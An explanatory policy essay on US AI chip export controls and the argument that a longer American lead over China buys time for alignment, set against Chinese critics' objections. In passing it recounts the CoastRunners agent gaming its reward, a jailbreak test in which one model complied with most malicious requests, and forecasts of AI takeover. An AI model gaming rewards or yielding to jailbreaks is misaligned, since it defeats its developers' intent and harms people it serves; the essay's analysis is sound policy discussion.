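# The Chinese argument that the US spends the time bought by chip controls on racing

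## US chip controls and the idea of a lead

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI systems. Some Western writers on AI safety defend these restrictions by arguing that a longer lead lets American developers spend some of it making powerful systems safe before anyone catches up. The US government itself rarely gives this reason. Chinese officials, scholars and commentators reply that Washington and American companies use the time to build stronger systems faster. They point out that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, and that his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race to win.

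An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a recipe for combining them with a user's input. Developers set the weights by training, in which the model makes a guess, a program measures the error, and every weight is adjusted slightly to reduce it, over trillions of words. Nearly all of this is multiplication that can run in parallel, which AI chips do well and ordinary processors do badly. This processing power is usually called compute. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far, can take tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes chips, and it needs more of them now that models reason at length before answering or work on a task for hours. Whoever controls the best chips therefore has some influence over who can build a frontier model and how widely people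 can use it. Compute denial is the attempt to use that influence by keeping a country's developers from advanced chips, remote use of those chips, or the machines that make them.

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult even with simple systems. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score would mean racing well. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared while crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players but never finished the race. The worry is that a similar gap between what developers reward and what they want could cause harm in far more capable systems. Research on closing that gap takes time.

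### The controls, October 2022 to November 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, issued its first sweeping rule. The rule required a licence to send China advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and much of the equipment for making them. It also covered many goods that foreign firms make with American technology. When announcing the rule, the bureau cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making and human rights abuses. In a later press release, it described the purpose more generally, as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

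Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded by designing slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the performance thresholds so that they covered these chips too. Commerce, which still gave a military reason for the controls, also extended licensing to more countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

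The Bureau of Industry and Security next extended the controls in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, which targeted China's own chip industry. The rule covered more kinds of chipmaking tools and, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor that supplies it with data. The Commerce Department said it wanted to weaken China's capacity to make chips for future weapons and for AI with military uses.

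The earlier controls targeted China and a limited set of other countries, but the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days in January 2025, covered the world. Carnegie Endowment analysts describe three groups of countries. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while arms-embargoed states, including China and Russia, remained shut out. In all other countries, each company could buy up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, per year without a licence, and each country was capped at 50,000 from 2025 to 2027. The rule also restricted the export of the most advanced models' weights. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the rule's official aim as keeping advanced AI from "malicious actors" while supplying buyers who accepted "safety and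 security mitigations". No other rule in the series comes as close to the language of AI safety. But the conditions that Carnegie lists are cybersecurity standards, reporting duties and limits on where chips may be located. They protect hardware and weights from theft and diversion, and do not address whether a model does what its developers intend.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

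By then the same administration had tightened the controls elsewhere. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to fit under the earlier thresholds. The H20 is mainly useful for inference, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critic's history of the controls from mid-2025, says their supporters saw it as the last chokepoint in hardware. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government justified the ban by citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences, and in August Trump confirmed a deal under which the company would hand over 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales with nearly the opposite of the reasoning behind compute denial, arguing that the H20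 was well below Nvidia's best and that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would license the H200, a considerably stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on January 15, so that officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips, and that the Chinese buyer screens its own users. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reports that the government also takes 25%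 of the price.

Officials justified this loosening on the same grounds that earlier officials had given for tightening, "the United States' technological superiority" and its leadership in AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, told the *New York Times*, "This decision is nuts." Many in Congress were also alarmed. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July 2026 senators were preparing to add three bipartisan bills tightening the controls to the annual defence bill.

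Throughout this period, Chinese companies could legally get around the restrictions by renting computing capacity. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security held that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without any chip entering China.

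The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule has exemptions, including one for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote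 access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Commerce considers likely routes for diversion, and formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule.

### Whose reason was alignment?

The text of the November rule comes closer than earlier rules did to what advocates of buying time want. Its stated aim, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to hinder companies from countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", an official term for AI, though it could easily be mistaken for a reference to the risks of machines beyond human control. According to an October 2026 Nextgov headline, the State Department ordered the phrase used in all its official communications. *BIS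 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives the familiar reason for the rule, that nobody should exploit sensitive American technology in ways that threaten national security.

In September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, Sullivan said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that for advanced chips it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was talking about strategic advantage and did not propose a particular use for the lead. The January 2026 rule sets a more modest goal, that China's advanced computing capabilities should "not exceed" those of the United States. The two positions imply very different chip policies, but neither mentions giving developers time for safety work.

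AI was a real motive for the 2022 controls, alongside weapons. Brookings cites the historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, for the view that "the real cause" was a judgement inside the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. That seems plausible, and it fits Sullivan's later writing, in which he argues that the right level of control depends largely on how near superintelligence is. But wanting to reach powerful AI first is different from wanting time to align it.

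The alignment motive developed mostly outside government. An article in the Cairo Review finds the idea of compute as a point of control in the AI alignment community, including in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI co-written by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, among others. The concern then was misuse by anyone, and China became the main target later. The article then traces the idea to Washington through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose large donors include Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the AI safety world. Several of the centre's former staff went on to work on the controls at the White House and the Commerce Department. This is a critic's reconstruction, and shared funders do not prove shared motives, but these links make it hard to claim that the people who wrote the rules had never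 heard the alignment case.

The law also makes it hard to infer motives from the rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which the bureau relies, allows controls for national security and foreign policy, so even an official who cared most about alignment would have had to write a national security rule. The public record therefore cannot rule out that someone in government had alignment in mind, but it does show that the government did not give alignment as the reason for these rules. Washington cannot have broken a promise to use the time for safety if it never made one. The Chinese criticism applies more to people who defended the controls by predicting that American developers would use the time well.

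Beijing's formal protests mostly address Washington's stated reasons for the controls. After the November rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and of "economic coercion", according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Whether that complaint is right is a separate question from whether a longer American lead would be good for safety.

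### Lead, time bought and usable delay

Much of the argument on both sides treats "the lead" as a single quantity. It helps to separate three.

A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of a named rival in capability. If an American company reaches some level of performance in January and the best Chinese developer reaches it the following January, the company's lead over China at that level is twelve months. The rival has to be named because a company may be a year ahead of one competitor and a few weeks ahead of another.

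Time bought is the part of the US lead over China that exists only because of compute denial. Some of the lead would exist anyway, because American companies have more capital and had a head start. If the lead is twelve months and would have been seven with free trade in chips, the controls have bought five months. Nobody can observe what the lead would have been, so any figure for time bought rests on a guess about a world without controls, including how hard China would have worked on its own chips.

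Usable delay is the time a leading developer can give up for safety and still stay ahead of its nearest rival. Suppose that the company in the example has an American competitor two months behind it. Its usable delay is then two months at most, however far back the Chinese developers are. Written out, with each gap measured from the leading developer:

time bought = (gap to China with controls) − (gap to China without them)

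usable delay = the smallest gap to any rival, Chinese or American

With these invented figures, the controls have bought five months, and the leader can use two of them. If Washington tightened the controls until the gap to China reached eighteen months, the time bought would rise to eleven months, but the usable delay would still be two. The usable delay would grow if the American competitor also slowed down, by agreement or because the law required it. The extra months from the chip controls would become available for safety work only if every American developer slowed down, because the limit would then be the gap to China.

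A company with a usable delay of two months can either pace or race. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Racing means putting faster capability growth ahead of safety work for fear that a rival will get there first.

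## The case that denying chips to China buys time for alignment

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made this argument in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked how he could support export controls after warning for years about races. Amodei said he still feared a race. He argued that if the two countries were level at every stage, both would find it rational to keep pushing because the economic and military value was so great. But if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be in front. He thought this was probably the best plan available, but also that it "may be futile".

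Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Compute denial slows Chinese developers.
2. Slowing them lengthens the American lead over China.
3. A longer lead allows American developers to delay more powerful systems and still stay ahead.
4. They will use that delay for alignment.
5. The extra time lowers the risk from the systems they eventually build.

Chinese critics dispute premise 4. Someone could accept that the controls work very well and still conclude that they do nothing for safety, because American developers never slow down. Amodei's own statement allows for this, since he said that developers could perhaps spend six months on safety, not that they would.

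### From chips to months

In the winter of 2024–25 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a lower cost, which raised the question of whether chip controls were still useful. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), answered that they mattered more than before. He imagined that a model costing $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million solves 40%, and one costing $100 million solves 60%. An invention that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. But companies spend as much as before, or more, to get a better model. An efficiency gain that DeepSeek discovers therefore helps whoever has the most chips to use it on.

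Amodei expected AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth around $1 billion. He reasoned that smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade but would struggle to hide ten billion, let alone a hundred. By this reasoning, the controls could keep China from getting enough chips for such AI even if many were smuggled in.

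Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) adds that a shortage of chips also slows the search for better methods, since researchers find them by running experiments. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese models are nevertheless close to American ones because Chinese companies smuggle in American chips or rent them abroad, and because they practise distillation, which means training a model on answers collected from a stronger one. Anthropic believes that closing both routes might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the US. This is a hope about future policy, and the paper puts the current lead only at "at least several months". Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it would gain commercially from the measures it recommends.

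Some people who want a long lead don't trust chip controls to provide it. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, is an early statement of the buying-time idea, but Aschenbrenner doubted that chips would be the tightest constraint on China. He thought Chinese factories could make adequate AI chips with older equipment, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance, and that China could build power plants much faster than the United States. He worried most about theft. Unless American companies locked down their research, he expected China to steal the methods and match American capabilities whatever the chip rules. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credits the controls with a commanding American lead in some key dimensions, but leaves open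 whether the effect will last.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei expects the controls to delay China for a few years at most, because after that China will make its own chips. That is enough for his purposes only because he expects the decisive period to fall within those years. If it comes much later, the delay will have ended before the extra time is needed.

If chip controls do buy months, those months could let American developers slow down without China overtaking them. Opponents of American AI safety bills had objected that if the United States slows itself down, China will jump ahead, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that this objection was "absolutely correct". A country can stay ahead by going faster or by holding its rival back, but going faster leaves less time to be careful. Holding the rival back avoids at least part of that problem, so it appeals to people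 who fear both Chinese dominance and badly made AI. To deal with competition among American companies, Amodei relied on a law that would bind them all, which is a large assumption.

The last step, from time to safety, is the hardest to quantify. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers the passage from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. In its illustration, this takes a year and a half at full speed and carries a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take over. With regulation that limits the risk each company may run, the chance falls to around 40%, and the United States still stays ahead of China. The forecasters offer these figures as an example and say they are highly uncertain about how fast progress will be and how hard alignment is. The figures illustrate how much some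 people think is at stake, and how much danger they expect to remain even if a government uses a lead well, but they are not evidence that delay works.

The timing of the delay also matters. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in that period than early, because the systems will be more dangerous by then and can help more with alignment research. Situational Awareness similarly describes a pause of perhaps six months in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", when AI is rapidly improving AI. Aschenbrenner also mentions moving a large share of a company's compute from building capability to alignment research instead of pausing.

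Safety may need very little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is too small to matter and could even favour America. If so, a developer can take these measures with hardly any lead, and the controls add little. If alignment takes ten years, no plausible set of controls will buy enough time. The buying-time argument is strongest between these extremes, where safety takes long enough that a company with a narrow lead would skip it but a company with a long lead could still do it.

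### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Without controls, Chinese developers would be 4 months behind the leading American company. With controls they are 10 months behind. The company does not fully trust its estimates of Chinese progress, so it insists on staying 3 months ahead. Leaving American rivals aside:

time bought = 10 − 4 = 6 months

usable delay with respect to China = 10 − 3 = 7 months

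Without the controls, the company could have delayed for only 4 − 3 = 1 month, so it can use all six months that the controls bought. This depends on the margin. A more nervous company that insisted on a 5-month margin would have had no usable delay without the controls and 5 months with them, because one of the six months would have gone toward its margin.

Now suppose the first company uses five of its seven months to develop faster, training its next systems when it could have held off and worked on the safety of the ones it had. That leaves two months for safety. It could have had one month without any controls, so the six months the controls added have produced one extra month of safety work. If the company uses six of the seven months for development, the controls add no safety work. If it uses all seven, it does less safety work than a careful company could have done without controls.

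The company can reply that months spent on development remain part of its lead. After a two-month delay, China is still 8 months behind, and the company can say it is saving the other five months for a more dangerous stage. That might be wise, given what the AI Futures Project says about timing. But outsiders cannot distinguish a company that is saving its lead from one that will never use it. The saved time will also shrink, unused, if the controls weaken or Chinese chips improve.

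The example assumes that each month of American delay brings China one month closer, but the gap may close more slowly. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and less advanced methods to steal. If each month of American delay also slowed Chinese developers by half a month, the company could hold back for 14 months before the gap fell from ten months to three.

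The American lead may also be better measured in compute than in months of research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US advantage lies in having about nine times China's AI compute. As AI does more of the research, extra compute allows a country to run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A leader that had paused could then quickly widen its lead again, so it might accept a smaller one during the pause. But this makes the pause depend even more on the chip controls, and Parrack treats their failure during a slowdown as one of the main objections to answer.

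Amodei imagined a 24-month lead, with 6 months spent on safety and 18 kept. If the rule is to spend a quarter of the lead, the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for would yield 3 to 6 months for safety. If the rule is to stay 18 months ahead, a 12-month lead would yield none. He was improvising in an interview and probably had neither rule in mind. But the choice of margin determines whether there is any usable delay, and Anthropic's 2028 paper does not state one. Without a stated margin, a company can always conclude that its lead is still too short to slow down.

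### What Amodei and Anthropic want the lead for

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written shortly before the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei does not mention time for alignment. He predicts that if China gets millions of chips, the world will be "bipolar", with very powerful AI in both the United States and China, and China may pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China does not get the chips, he expects a "unipolar" world, at least for a while, in which only the United States and its allies have very powerful AI. In a footnote he says he does not want to deny anyone the scientific and medical benefits, and that the goal is to prevent authoritarian countries "from gaining military dominance".

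He also says AI may help build better AI, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. This fits poorly with the plan he described to Schneider. If a lead compounds, a company loses more by giving up a month of it early than by giving up a month later, which makes the company reluctant to give up any of its lead.

A year later, both reasons appear in Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Discussing the threat of AI-enabled dictatorship, he calls withholding chips and chipmaking tools from the Chinese Communist Party perhaps the most important single action available, because of the risk of repression and conquest. Near the end he gives the safety reason, which is that denying chips creates a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully while still comfortably beating the autocracies. He hopes for only a "slight moderation" in the pace of development,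 and calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Amodei did not promise a long pause, so a critic who accuses Anthropic of failing to deliver one would be mistaken.

In the 2028 paper, Anthropic puts much more weight on who leads than on what the leader does with the time. It describes one good and one bad version of 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. The "breathing room" this gives is for democracies to set rules and norms. The lead also brings better cyber defence, a deterrent against aggression, more customers abroad, and leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. A country that used much of its lead to slow down would expect the lead to shrink, so a growing lead suggests that little of it is being used that way. Anthropic's three final recommendations are to close the gaps in the chip controls,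 stop distillation, and promote exports of American AI. None of the three is for American developers to slow down.

The paper does discuss safety, mostly as a benefit of reduced competitive pressure. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models are level or close behind, companies in both countries will rush out new models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This claim is more modest than the buying-time argument and easier to believe. It requires only that companies and legislators behave somewhat better when they are less frightened, not that anyone set aside six months. But it is still a prediction about American behaviour, so the Chinese objection applies to it too.

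Anthropic also thinks American developers are more careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards. One DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. If that difference holds, a longer American lead could reduce some risks even without any delay in development. However, these figures concern misuse by people and are little evidence of whether a much more capable model would pursue the goals its developers intend.

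Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told the Senate in December 2025 that the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible", the same phrase Sullivan had used three years earlier. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, argued on grounds of power. He wanted the United States to stay dominant in AI, with the military and economic benefits of that position, and he wanted an order in which AI reflects democratic values.

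Of these purposes, only alignment requires a developer to give up some of the lead. Military balance requires the United States to keep its lead, and so does democratic advantage, since a country that wants to set the rules for a technology benefits from staying well ahead. Advocates can sincerely hold all of these aims, and Amodei seems to, but the military and political reasons for having a lead are also reasons not to delay a model.

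Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. *Situational Awareness* proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules. Under Salib's plan, the United States would give up trade restrictions in exchange for an agreement, whereas the buying-time argument requires chip controls to stay in place for as long as the delay lasts.

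Outsiders who describe the policy often assume that the United States would use the time for the opposite purpose to Amodei's. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a chip-security bill then before Congress as aiming to slow Chinese AI and give the United States "more time to advance domestic AI capabilities". The first three premises would support that aim equally well.

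### Advocates outside Anthropic

Several months before Amodei's interview, Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get alignment right. A lead of two months rather than two years, he wrote, might leave no margin for managing the danger. But he too combines the safety case with a military one. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and thinks even a few months might be decisive. A government that believed a few months could be decisive would find it very hard to give up six months of its lead for alignment work.

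The AI Futures Project starts with the case for slowing American companies, which its forecasters favour because they want to minimise the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. They treat China as a limit on how far the slowdown can go. Parrack likewise asks whether the United States can safely slow down. In this version of the argument, premise 4 no longer depends on companies choosing to spend the time on alignment, because the government would make them do it. That makes the argument considerably stronger, though it is still uncertain whether the government would act.

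In May 2025, as the Trump administration was abandoning the diffusion rule, an online discussion included a case for chip controls that does not depend on American advantage. Zvi (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, told officials who wanted to win the race that giving away chips was a poor way to do it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent commentator on AI, does not think that winning should come before human survival. One reader, orthonormal, explained the apparent contradiction by saying that Mowshowitz believes nobody should build superintelligence soon, and that this belief also supports restricting chips. Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, argued that if the chips stay in Western hands, a government that came to see the danger could more easily ban the research, by controlling the supply or by negotiating with China.

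Ruthenis found this fairly persuasive but would have given it up for a few more years before anyone builds AI that matches people in all areas. On this view, Chinese companies were followers with little wish to race unless American companies provoked them, so American mistakes with chips might even help. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to Mowshowitz's whole approach, asking whether urging Washington to try harder to win wasn't the exact opposite of what would promote international cooperation. His objection is also a problem for the buying-time argument, because an advocate who persuades officials by talking about the race may get the controls but leave those officials with no intention of slowing down.

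## What the Chinese critics say

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay asking American developers to slow the growth of frontier AI and Washington to tighten its restrictions on China, so that the developers would stay ahead even as they slowed down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk each backed some version of slowing down. China's foreign ministry responded within days, as did Chinese newspapers, professors and bloggers. Much of what Chinese critics have said about AI safety and the American lead dates from that month.

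Four complaints run through their answers, often within a single article:

- Racing: the United States uses its lead to build stronger systems faster, when it could use it to make them safe.
- Containment: safety is a pretext for holding China back.
- Profit: talk of danger raises the value of American AI companies and protects them from cheaper rivals.
- Contradiction: Washington cannot deny China chips and also expect its help with safety.

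Only the racing complaint directly disputes premise 4 of the buying-time argument, that American developers will use the delay for alignment. Premise 4 could be true even if all the other complaints were justified. For example, a company might support chip controls to get rid of cheap competitors and still spend the extra months on safety work.

In about two dozen Chinese statements from early 2025 to October 2026, no critic says outright that chip controls buy the United States time and that it spends that time racing. Four come close, and most of the others write about containment, profit or both.

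### Containment

Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, answered Amodei the next day with an editorial calling his essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial said the essay's real aim was to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as translated in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The full Chinese text, in Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), describes a plan in which the United States first gets a stranglehold on China's supplies to open up a gap, then makes a conditional offer to negotiate a joint slowdown. The editorial accepts that loss of control over AI is a danger to everyone. It argues that shutting Chinese companies out of the global AI industry would increase that danger, though it does not explain how.

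Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times and one of China's best-known commentators, is more generous about Amodei's motives. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (roughly, "Amodei wants to turn a frontier slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI"), Hu (2026) believes that Amodei does want to remove a real risk, but that he also wants to hold back Chinese competitors and says so openly. Hu adds that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, not the reverse, so what Washington could do with a slowdown matters more than what Amodei intended.

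Hu is right that the aim is stated openly. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. This openness makes the charge of "pretext" the weakest part of the containment complaint. The critics can use the prediction to show that Amodei wants China to fall behind, but it doesn't show that his fear of losing control of AI is fake.

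Li Yuhua, writing for the WeChat channel Dixian Siwei, thinks the slowdown itself is a trap for China. Li's article, which the business site Huxiu republished as *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026), compares it to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. If China joins a slowdown that relies on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification, American industry standards could become the international rules and limit how fast China catches up. If China stays out, Americans can accuse it of refusing to take responsibility for global safety. According to Li, Amodei's logic allows the United States to slow down a little for safety, but not to let China narrow the gap. Li means this as an accusation, but it is also a fair summary of the buying-time plan.

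Other critics go further. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Chinese experts think Amodei and his American opponents are both trying to contain China. One opponent, House Speaker Mike Johnson, said the US would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. If the experts are right, American companies could not answer the complaint by changing their pace, since speeding up and slowing down would both count as containment. The complaint about racing is easier to test, because an American company with a lead could answer it by giving up some of that lead.

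The ministries were less specific. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His complaint was about rivalry in general and did not mention what the United States does with its lead. Three days earlier, before the essay came out, his colleague Mao Ning had objected to attacks on China.

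The commerce ministry's statement also came before the essay, on September 9, and responded to an American security notice about distillation. In Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson calls distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The spokesperson accuses Washington of maintaining a "compute monopoly" and tying the interests of particular companies to national security. The spokesperson also says China is willing to hold talks on AI risks, and threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The statement makes both the containment and profit complaints but doesn't mention racing.

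Chinese scholars and commentators had been complaining about containment for months. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports researcher Gao Lingyun's argument that national security loses its moral authority as a reason for policy when governments define it arbitrarily. In June, Wang and Zhang (2026) made a similar case in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, published in the state-run China Daily. They wrote after the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, which led the company to take the models offline worldwide.

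### Profit

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Amodei had several motives, some commercial. Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, now compete with Anthropic's closed ones on cost and performance, and for developers' loyalty. She thinks he wants to restrict Chinese access to American models to protect his company's position.

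Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, described a less obvious benefit to AI companies. When people believe that AI will decide national security or the future of civilisation, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology firm, which raises its valuation and the barriers for newcomers. Liu nevertheless said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

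Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, had made the profit complaint in May, when Anthropic published its 2028 paper. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, Tang and Hu (2026) said that the paper's hope of a 12-to-24-month lead was essentially about protecting the company's business. In June, the newspaper's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) added that 50 million tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for AI output, reportedly cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's.

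*America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the most careful version of the profit complaint. It argues that American companies spend billions of dollars, sometimes tens of billions, on a single training run for a frontier model. If a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply through distillation, that spending becomes a burden, and the companies look to the government to protect their returns. The paper also describes a change at the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 to advance safety research. By April 2026 the first three were reportedly using it to share information about Chinese distillation. This commercial use of a safety organisation is better evidence for the profit complaint than guesses about Amodei's character.

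Li argues that Anthropic wants its strengths in safety to become the industry standard, OpenAI needs a rest from an expensive building contest, and Musk wants time for his AI company to catch up. These guesses are plausible, and many Americans make similar ones. Global Times quotes the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said that Amodei's proposals would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic.

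The market's reaction does not fit the idea that the essay was an advertisement. On the following Monday, shares in the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 4%, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 13%, according to the Phoenix AI Institute's *AI巨头们要减速，华尔街和特朗普都不答应* (2026). Investors evidently took the call to slow down as bad news for the industry. But Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, so the fall is weak evidence about whether the essay helped the company, and the warning could be true even if Anthropic profited from it.

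### Contradiction

Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecoms and technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei's argument was biased and contradictory. Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, but in the same essay he asks for limits on chips, computing power and models to slow China down. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the nationalist news site Guancha, describes a similar conflict in the American technology world, which fears both that AI will get out of control and that China will overtake it.

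Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, explaining Beijing's view more than arguing for it, asked, if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

The two policies do not strictly contradict each other. The United States negotiated arms limits with the Soviet Union while keeping Western technology from it, and Amodei's essay draws on those negotiations. But the policies are hard to combine in practice, because a joint slowdown would need inspections, and a country has little reason to open its data centres to a rival that has announced it wants to stay ahead.

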